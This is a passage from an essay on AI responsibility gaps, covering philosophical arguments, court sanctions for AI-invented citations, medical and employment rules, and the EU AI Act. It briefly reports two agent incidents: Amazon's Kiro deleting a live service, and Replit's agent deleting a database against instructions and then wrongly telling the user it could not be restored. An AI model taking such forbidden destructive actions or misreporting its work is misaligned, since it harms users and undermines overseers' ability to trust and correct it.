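2. Some machines change how they behave while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, some of the harm these machines cause has no responsible person.

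Matthias mostly assumes that the machine can't be responsible. Danaher (2022) states this assumption explicitly in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*.

Matthias thought that society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law. He wanted to avoid unjustly blaming people for things they couldn't control. He also anticipated the reply that a human expert could check the machine's work and answer for it. One of his examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Offices usually do have an expert, though she may have only six minutes to check each item.

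The memo assistant fits this argument less well than the lifts do. Such assistants don't usually retrain themselves during use, and anyone at the firm could have opened the lease. But nobody could have predicted that the assistant would misread this particular rent, so it still matters how much a person has to foresee before she is responsible.

If the assistant gets one figure in 200 wrong and the finance team puts 400 figures a week through it, an average of two a week will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is about 87%. Whoever bought the assistant can know roughly how many errors to expect, even though she can't know that the warehouse rent will be among them.

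In a footnote, Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this sort and dismisses it because it is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility doesn't normally require a guarantee. A haulage firm that skips brake inspections can't predict which of its lorries will crash, and people rightly blame it when one does. Matthias allows that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning. He calls that a different point, and much of the later debate is about whether it is.

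### Many hands

Governments had trouble working out who was responsible for a decision long before machine learning. In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote about the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson thought it was usually possible to look at what each official had contributed and whether her excuse was any good. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish a minister who knew nothing, and he rejected blaming everyone, because that treats a clerk who objected to the decision the same as a colleague who insisted on it.

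A committee of three can produce the same problem. Suppose a firm's directors vote on two questions and will rent the warehouse if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| | Can the firm afford it? | Is the location good? | Would this director rent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales director | Yes | No | No |
| Operations director | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, under the rule |

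A committee of three directors rents a warehouse that two of them think it shouldn't rent. If the deal goes badly, the sales and operations directors can truthfully say they were against it, and the finance director can say she had only one vote in three. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reviews research on votes like this, known as the *discursive dilemma*. It reports Braham and van Hees's result that, in a setting of this kind, a group can avoid both a responsibility gap and a fragmentation of responsibility only by letting one person determine the decision. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people answer for different parts of the decision and nobody answers for the whole.

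An AI agent that merges several people's notes into one recommendation can do what this voting rule does, except that nobody sees the votes.

Members of a group can also excuse themselves by saying that the result would have happened anyway. If all three directors vote yes to both questions, each can say that the lease would have gone through without her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test from legal theory that addresses this excuse. Under the test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Two yes votes are enough, and each vote is necessary within any pair, so all three votes count as causes.

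Causing something isn't enough for moral responsibility, as Porter and colleagues point out, but having many contributors doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap, because the number of people involved doesn't change what each of them knew or could have done. A harm with ten contributors may have ten responsible people, which is awkward for whoever has to deal with it but isn't a gap.

Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), found four barriers to accountability in computing. One was the problem of many hands. Another was bugs, because people who think bugs are inevitable don't expect anyone to answer for a particular one. People also blamed the computer, which tended to end the questioning. And companies claimed ownership rights over their software while refusing liability for what it did.

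All four could arise in the warehouse case. The finance committee might hear that AI makes mistakes sometimes, that the assistant wrote the figure and that the vendor's contract excludes losses of this kind. None of those excuses depends on machine learning. But AI can make an error harder to trace, because an engineer can often find the line of code behind an ordinary bug, while nobody can point to a line that turned "month" into "quarter".

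### Four gaps in one memo

"Responsibility" has several meanings, so a responsibility gap can mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only a gap in *culpability*, or deserved blame, and that three other gaps need separate attention.

| Gap | What is missing | In the memo case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Arises only if every excuse holds, including that of the boss who set the pace |
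| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people around them | The analyst can explain why she didn't open the lease, but nobody can explain why the assistant wrote "quarter" |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Doesn't arise, because the firm is private |
| Active responsibility | People who know that it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The analyst and the manager each thought the other was checking the rent |

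The gap in active responsibility did the most damage here. It opened when the firm installed the assistant without deciding who would check its figures against the source, long before there was an error to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say this gap can take two forms. Some people don't realise they have an obligation, while others know it but lack the training or motivation to act on it, or can't resist pressure from above. The analyst had the first problem. She would have had the second if her manager had told her to check the rent but given her only five minutes per memo.

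The missing explanation may not matter much in the memo case. If the analyst had mistyped the rent herself, she could hardly have explained the slip any better, and the committee would have cared more about why nobody caught it. An explanation matters much more when someone is entitled to reasons, like a customer whose bank refuses a loan. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain her diagnosis to the patient because it came from an opaque system.

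Public accountability would become a problem if a city council rented the warehouse and residents asked how the figure got into its budget. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into how automation changes who makes decisions in public agencies. Officials who met citizens used to make many of these decisions. Now programmers who turn laws into software and analysts who prepare the data make some of them, and citizens rarely meet these specialists. They often work for private contractors, and some contractors for US state welfare systems couldn't or wouldn't explain the systems' mistakes.

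*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility with AI, but no culpability gap. The result for the memo is similar if at least one of the excuses fails.

### The case against gaps

Himmelreich (2019) denies the premise that nobody has enough control. Writing about autonomous weapons, he argues that a commander does have some control over whether the weapon inflicts unwarranted harm, and he takes steps towards the general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A commander decides whether to use the weapon, even if she doesn't pick its target. Similarly, people hold a dog owner responsible when his dog bites someone.

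In an office, this argument places responsibility higher up the hierarchy. The executive who bought the assistant could have refused it, limited it to low-stakes documents or paid for more checking. The analyst wasn't in command of anything, so the argument gives no reason to blame her.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that the argument's conclusion describes a gap. On Danaher's summary, Tigard says that there is no gap if investigators can trace the harm to a responsible human. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then demanding that someone be responsible is a mistake, just as it would be after a storm. Tigard also leaves room for holding certain machines responsible in certain senses, and the philosopher Christian List has compared AI systems to group agents such as companies. Holding machines responsible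 would mean rejecting the premise that they can't be, though somebody would still have to fund the machine and speak for it.

Together these arguments make a strong case against a responsibility gap. An AI system is in an office because someone bought it, gave it permissions and decided how much checking to pay for. If those people were careless, they are responsible. If they took all reasonable care, any harm is an accident, and people have always had accidents without concluding that there is a gap in morality. Matthias describes an accident of this kind. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible, and in this version of the example the vehicle hasn't learned anything.

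According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller accept that AI creates some culpability gaps but deny that these gaps are new or necessarily a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved was careful. Simpson and Müller think such failures are acceptable if society reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and sets the tolerance for failure as low as technically feasible.

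Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers broadly agree on what it means for a bridge, but there is no such agreement for AI. Nobody can yet say whether reasonable care for an AI-drafted budget memo means reading the whole lease, checking every figure or checking one in ten. Until that is settled, almost anyone can claim to have been as careful as was normal. The sceptics are probably right that a harm with no responsible person is just an accident, but which harms count as accidents depends on what reasonable care means.

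Large numbers of excuses are harmful even if each one is legitimate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less reason to prevent errors, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation. Angry people may also look for a scapegoat.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of the disagreement to a dispute that predates AI, over what role reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should play in a theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on facts about knowledge and control can conclude that nobody in the opening version of the memo case meets the conditions, and need not look further. But a person who starts from reactive attitudes will notice that people at the firm still feel wronged and have nobody to resent.

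### Owning up without being at fault

A parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's vase will usually apologise and pay for it, although nobody thinks she did anything wrong. Some philosophers would deal with responsibility gaps the same way. They accept that nobody deserves blame, but think a person can take responsibility without being at fault.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that people who design computer systems have an ethical duty to answer for them, even when any harm that follows isn't their fault. Nyholm and Lang propose something similar for opaque AI in healthcare, except that taking responsibility is voluntary. They think doctors can permissibly use such systems if the relevant people and organisations agree to take some responsibility for things that are, strictly speaking, not their fault.

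At the firm, the executive who bought the assistant could tell the finance committee that the loss came from her decision, pay for it out of her own budget and change how the team checks figures. That would protect the analyst's promotion and give the committee someone to question. The executive would also have to give something up, which distinguishes taking responsibility from only saying that she does.

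A voluntary scheme is weak because the wrong people may volunteer. A conscientious analyst is likely to feel bad about the memo and apologize, while a cautious executive may ask a lawyer first. If the firm accepts the analyst's apology and closes the matter, she has become a moral crumple zone by her own choice. Goetze's version is better in this respect because it places the duty on the people who design the systems, whether or not they want to accept it.

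### Gaps worth having

Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and thinks some of these gaps are welcome. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, so whatever a person does leaves something morally wrong behind. He gives the example of a doctor who has the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50.

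According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that there was a right answer. They may make the choice and live with it, which can be a heavy psychological burden. Or they may delegate it, which usually just moves the burden to another person. A machine doesn't suffer from having made the choice, so delegating to one can spare people the burden. But this works only if people accept the responsibility gap, because if the hospital blames the doctor for the machine's choice, the burden returns to her.

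Danaher says that this is only sometimes true and that some systems make the burden heavier. The designers of a self-driving car, for instance, may have to decide in advance whom it should hit in an unavoidable crash, a choice a human driver would make in a panic, if at all.

Very little office work involves tragic choices. No competing obligation made it reasonable to report the warehouse's monthly rent of $41,000 as quarterly. Deciding which of two good employees to lay off is closer to a tragic choice. A manager might be glad to leave that decision to a system, but the employee who loses the job may well want to argue with someone, and a responsibility gap leaves them nobody to argue with. Danaher's case for such gaps is strongest where the person affected would also prefer that no human had chosen.

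### Responsibility that is too thin to use

Recent arguments about AI agents are more concerned that responsibility will become too thin to have any effect than that it will disappear. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argues that AI can act effectively without understanding or intending anything, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his talks. Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, summarises a 2025 article in which Floridi calls the result *responsibility evaporation*. When an agent causes harm, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the agent but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour, so each has some responsibility but none has enough.

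Financial liability can be split among so many parties that it isn't worth collecting. If 1,000 parties shared a $300,000 loss evenly, each would owe $300, and the firm would spend more than that on collecting it. But if only a user, an operator and a developer shared the loss, each would owe $100,000, which is worth a lawsuit. Blame doesn't have to shrink when it is shared. If two people each knew that a machine was dangerous and left it running, neither is half as guilty because of the other. Sharing responsibility therefore makes it disappear only if there are very many contributors or if people habitually treat "partly responsible" as "not responsible", and organisations can do something about that habit.

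*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility for a harm as a number between 0 and 1. The share is proportional to the party's causal contribution, but it is zero if the party couldn't reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. The paper calls any responsibility not assigned to individual parties *residual institutional responsibility*.

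Suppose someone estimates that the vendor contributed 0.5 of the warehouse loss, the analyst and the manager 0.2 each, and the executive 0.1. If shares of responsibility equal contributions, and only the analyst and the manager could have foreseen the error, they carry 0.4 between them and the residue is 0.6. If the executive should have foreseen it too, the residue falls to 0.5.

This approach leaves no responsibility unassigned, because an institution has to answer for whatever the individuals don't. But the shares are hard to determine. A check by either the analyst or the manager would have prevented the entire loss, so on one natural measure each of them contributed 100%. Any division into 0.2 and 0.2 depends on a judgement about who ought to have checked, which is what the committee wanted to learn from the calculation.

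When several AI agents contribute to a result, it may be unclear how far back to trace responsibility for an error. The analyst's agent might get the rent from an estate agent's software, which got it from the landlord's. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique and logical end. It suggests that investigators will often have to settle for a reasonable compromise, and that evidence of negligence could change how blame is divided. Negligence offers investigators a practical place to stop, because they can look for someone who ran an agent carelessly without first reconstructing everything the agents sent each other.

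*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds a reason to look for who is responsible before anything fails. An agent that directs payments or runs part of a supply chain could become too big to fail, like some banks. If nobody can switch it off without serious disruption, its users may keep relying on it even when they can't say who answers for it.

### Nobody, somebody unknown, or the wrong person

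People use "responsibility gap" for situations that need different remedies. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* separates cases where it is hard to establish who is responsible from cases where there is no one to hold to account. An organisation may also quickly name the wrong person as responsible.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud computing costs. It deleted the live version of the service and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer's permissions had been too broad. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats the case as a failure that no human could have prevented.

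That may be true of the engineer once the agent had started. But Medsker and Virmani also report that Amazon's rule requiring two people's approval was written for human engineers and that nobody had extended it to agents. Whoever was in charge of the rule could have extended it beforehand, so on this account there was no gap in responsibility. Amazon blamed the person nearest the accident, which Porter and colleagues would describe as overloading one actor with responsibility while others evade it.

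In other cases somebody is responsible but nobody can find out who. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe government systems in which many agencies exchange and reuse data, so a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not know whom to ask. A clerk may have typed her income incorrectly four years ago. The clerk had a duty to get it right and the means to do so, and all that is missing is evidence of who it was. The closed chat session in the memo case creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

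An AI agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. In 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding platform when its agent deleted a database of more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction not to touch live data. According to Medsker and Virmani, the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. They want systems to write logs as they act, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's later explanation.

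Nobody is responsible for a harm only if everyone who could have prevented it has a good excuse, including the people who chose the system, gave it permissions and decided how much checking to pay for. Some cases will meet this condition. The executive on the 34th floor may simply have been unlucky, if the lift maker warned its customers and the building had a working staircase. The remaining question is then who should bear the cost, and Matthias notes that societies already spread such costs through taxes and insurance.

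In the version of the memo case where everyone has an excuse, the boss's excuse deserves the closest examination. She had seen test results in which the assistant almost never misread a lease. If the vendor had tested it on short, typed leases, and the firm's leases were forty-page scans with handwritten amendments, she should have asked whether the results applied. If the test leases were like the firm's, and she had arranged spot checks that happened to miss this error, the firm was probably just unlucky.

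## Duties set by courts, professions, regulators and employers

Whether the boss was careful enough depends on how much care an AI-drafted memo requires, and nobody at the firm had decided that. Some courts, professional bodies and regulators have decided it for the work they oversee. They specify in advance who must check AI-assisted work and who answers for errors, though they don't all choose the same person.

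### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Lawyers have the most developed rules, probably because one of their mistakes, citing a court decision that doesn't exist, is easy to prove. They support their arguments with earlier decisions, and a language model can invent a convincing one, complete with a date and quotations. If the opposing lawyer can't find the decision, they can tell the judge.

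In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

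US federal courts can already hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who presents a document to a court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. A lawyer who honestly believed the software has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked up the case.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained how its model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules. Under it, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they need to check its output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's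 summaries against a sample of the contracts and found them accurate.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts for a draft can also bill for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved. Her checking therefore appears on the bill, while in most offices this work is hidden.

Judges allow less discretion over court filings. A California appeals court wrote in 2025 that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a more recent change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

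Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

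The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth, but that covers less than eight weeks and will probably rise as he finds more decisions from that period. He mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and he thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair given the millions of documents courts receive, although the database can include only the inventions that somebody noticed.

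The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside. A free search tool can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. Lawyers could have avoided most of the embarrassment so far by running that search, but the search alone doesn't meet the rules' requirements.

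### A supervisor who hadn't read the brief

These penalties usually fall on whoever filed the document. But in *Hill v. Workday*, in April 2026, a federal judge in the Northern District of California in San Francisco penalised Lenden Webb, the owner of a small law firm, over a brief he had neither written nor signed. His associate Katherine Cervantes had signed and filed the brief, which cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented a real one. Webb's name was also in the signature block, but he hadn't read the brief. When the judge demanded an explanation, Webb assumed the order wasn't meant for him, because he had done none of the research or drafting.

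Judge Peter Kang disagreed. California's professional rules require a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and this duty is separate from the associate's own. Kang had already sanctioned Cervantes. He ordered Webb to pay $1,001 personally, circulate the order within the firm, and take two hours of training on supervision and two on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the case as apparently rare because the main ground for the sanctions was the failure to supervise.

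Webb differs from the operators in Elish's accidents because he ran the firm that used the AI tool, had trained Cervantes, and could have read the brief. He had seen the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but told the court that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could invent a case. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools have presumably improved, but a buyer could have known that the promise was unrealistic.

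Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, read every pleading and check its citations. Suppose a partner supervises five lawyers who each file two briefs a week, with 15 citations per brief. At ten minutes a citation, checking them would take the partner 25 hours a week. A partner without that time has to file less or share the supervision, so this rule limits a firm's output to what its senior people can check. Software teams have no such rule, so their agents can produce far more changes than reviewers have time to read.

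Judges have shown little sympathy for lawyers who were short of time or trusted a colleague. The *Hill* order cites an Indiana lawyer who said he didn't have time to carefully review a brief his paralegal had drafted. The court sanctioned him. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction With a Twist* describes a partner who blamed the contract lawyer she had hired and the junior who was supposed to supervise that lawyer. The court held that she couldn't delegate her duty to make sure a brief she signed had support.

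This is harsh, but a lawyer can usually ask the court for more time or decline to file. An associate whose boss sets the deadlines has less choice, so it makes sense for courts to consider the boss's responsibility as well.

Lacking an AI policy can count against a firm's lawyers, but having one doesn't necessarily protect them. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case, the court sanctioned three supervising lawyers partly because they had no firm policy on AI, and the judge wrote that a firm's silence "does not immunize it; it implicates it". In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, a large firm had both training and an AI policy. The judge did not sanction the firm, but she thought a fine was too weak for the lawyers responsible, including a partner who had checked none of the citations. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case, and ordered them to show her decision to their clients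 and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their other cases.

Other judges have divided responsibility differently. In 2025, a retired judge overseeing part of a California case fined two firms $31,100 jointly but did not fine the individual lawyers, calling the affair "a collective debacle", as ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* reports. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In *Mattox*, the court rebuked a local lawyer for putting his name on filings that didn't deserve it.

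Lawyers who take responsibility for AI errors can still face heavy penalties. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who did so paid the largest fine, $5,000, and lost his permission to appear in that court (Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026)). Two others paid $3,000 each, and one of them had to certify his firm's procedures for preventing a repeat.

Lying about AI errors is much worse than making them. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a Cleveland lawyer cited four invented cases and, when told to produce them, sent the court 1,395 pages of other decisions. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments, so AI was only part of the reason.

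The federal court in that case declined to hold her client in contempt, but a lawyer's misconduct can still harm the client. In February 2026, a New York judge imposed a case-ending sanction because a lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings (National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026)). Such a sanction also takes away the client's chance to argue the case.

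Kang's court also requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing for him to keep records, such as their prompts, that can prove they followed his order. If the warehouse firm had had a similar rule, the finance committee could have read the analyst's chat session.

### Doctors who follow the AI and doctors who don't

Nobody can look up the right reading of a faint shadow on an X-ray the way a judge can look up a case, so medical bodies have concentrated on the doctor's reasons. Guidance published in 2024 by the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, holds the doctor who uses AI responsible for the resulting care. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give an evidence-based rationale, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

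Under the guidance, doctors who depart from the AI's recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly. This is slightly lopsided, since doctors need a reason either way but must write it down only when they disagree. Like the recruiters, doctors may find it easier to agree, especially since jurors can be harder on those who dismiss a correct AI flag. A board that wanted doctors to think equally hard either way could ask them to note their reason in both cases, though this would add paperwork.

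The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, says liability should rest with whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. In its view, anyone who requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk should carry all the applicable liability. This approach would also help the bankers, since their employers chose the loan system. But it is a lobbying position that courts don't have to follow.

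Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an AI system refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional has to make that decision, so the person who answers for a refusal also has the power to approve the treatment. But requiring a professional to decide doesn't ensure that they have time to use that power.

### Why an AI system can't be an author

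In the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a few researchers listed it as a co-author. Journals soon stopped this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy. The committee decided in 2023 that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals across all fields, has also said that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

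A paper's human authors answer for all of it, however much an AI wrote. The medical editors also expect each author to be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which parts. A statistician on a ten-author paper can name the colleague who ran the laboratory tests, but if a chatbot wrote the literature review, she has to be able to name a co-author who is responsible for that too. If nobody takes responsibility for it, none of the ten can properly meet the conditions for authorship.

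Editors have less power than judges to enforce this. They can correct or retract a paper, or report the authors to their university. They also ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but authors have a reason not to if they expect readers to think less of the paper as a result.

### When the firm answers to outsiders

Customers don't usually know which employee wrote what they read, and the law doesn't require them to find out. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

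Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Medsker and Virmani recount that the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. It held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

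Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This put the duty to check on the company. In the offices described in the workslop surveys, by contrast, whoever receives a document has to find its mistakes.

Medsker and Virmani point out that conditions favoured Moffatt, who had suffered a small, definite loss with one obvious cause and had a tribunal to hear him. A borrower whose application had been scored by three different systems would have a harder time. No individual employee answered to Moffatt, and it is hard to see who should have, since nobody wrote that reply.

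In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, then noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that its human authors had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

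Here too, the firm answered for the error. Deloitte's contract was with the government, so the government didn't need to know which consultant had failed to check the references. Any loss of a bonus or job over it was between Deloitte and its staff.

A partial refund is a mild consequence. Deloitte kept most of the fee for a report whose references it evidently hadn't checked, and a reader whom neither side was paying checked them instead. The bad publicity probably hurt the firm more than the refund did. A government that wanted a stronger incentive could, for example, write its next contract to withhold the whole fee until someone has verified every source.

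### When it is fair to discipline an employee

After paying for an AI error, a company may hold the employee responsible. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) cites an IBM survey in which 43% of 8,800 employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong.

Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, says employers should treat AI like any other work tool. If an employee knew the policy, had training and ignored both, discipline is appropriate. Her example is someone who copies an AI answer to a client without reviewing it and causes serious damage. It doesn't matter much whether the company had approved the tool, because the fault lies in passing on the answer unreviewed. Lapointe sees it differently if the employee followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked, but a mistake still got through. She advises against automatic penalties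 and wants employers to investigate and hear the employee out first.

By this test, the warehouse firm has a weak case against its analyst. It gave her the assistant and had no rule that anyone forwarding a figure must check it against the source. Discipline would be easier to justify if the firm introduced such a rule and trained her on it, and she then ignored it.

But the test doesn't account for time. A firm could require a human review of every AI draft and also expect thirty memos a day. The analyst could then meet her target only by breaking the policy, and the firm could punish her for it whenever something went wrong. To judge her fairly, investigators would have to ask whether anyone could have followed the rule at that pace.

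Much also depends on whether someone outside the company can review the punishment. In unionised workplaces in the US and Canada, an employer generally needs just cause for discipline, and an independent arbitrator decides disputes. American arbitrators often draw on seven questions that one of them, Carroll Daugherty, set out in 1966, including whether the worker had warning, whether the rule was reasonable, and whether the employer had treated others the same way. An analyst whose whole team forwards drafts unread would have a good argument on the last of these. Most American private-sector workers have no union and work "at will". Their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason, fair or not, and don't have to follow Lapointe's advice.

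### Protection for people who overrule the system

Employees who overrule an AI system may need more protection than those who follow it, since they can't point to its recommendation if they are wrong. In the IBM survey, 41% of heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging AI outputs. At companies where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where the department only advised. Companies that give human resources this role may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the role may not account for the whole difference.

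Explicit legal protection for staff who oversee automated systems is rare. The clearest example is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law for companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. These companies must have enough staff to oversee the automated systems that make or support decisions about workers. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

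The protection covers only people whose role is oversight. A driver who ignores the app's route because the road is flooded would have to rely on other rules.

Unions have won some related rights. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, companies couldn't require writers to use AI and had to tell them if material they were given was AI-generated. Writers could refuse the tool without having to show that it was wrong, which is simpler than overruling it. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, includes the right to exercise professional judgment in its demands on AI. That right would help a nurse who thinks a sepsis alert is mistaken more than a right to refuse the software would, because she may want most of its alerts.

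### What the EU's AI Act asks of employers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed attempt by a regulator to divide these duties. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and the law lists the uses that count as high-risk. If an employer in the EU used some of the systems described earlier, the Act would treat them as follows:

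| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The German bank's loan system | Yes | It assesses whether individuals are creditworthy |
| Personality scores for job candidates | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Shift assignments for crew members | Probably, if it favours faster workers | The list includes allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits |
| The assistant that drafted the warehouse memo | No | Budget memos aren't on the list |
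| Coding agents | Usually not | Writing software isn't on the list |

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people who have the "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

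Reviewers need time, competence, information and the power to refuse. The two articles cover the last three but don't mention time, and regulators and courts will have to decide whether "necessary support" includes it. If it doesn't, an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority and give her six minutes per case. Green's doubts about whether required oversight works would apply to her too.

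Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it and the main reasons for it. A customer of the German bank could therefore ask what the system had contributed, and a consultant who blamed inflation would be giving a false official answer on the bank's behalf.

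All these duties fall on organisations, which can be fined for breaking them, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The overseer answers only to her employer, which protects her from the regulator. But the AI Act, unlike the Platform Work Directive, has no rule against disciplining her for overriding the system.

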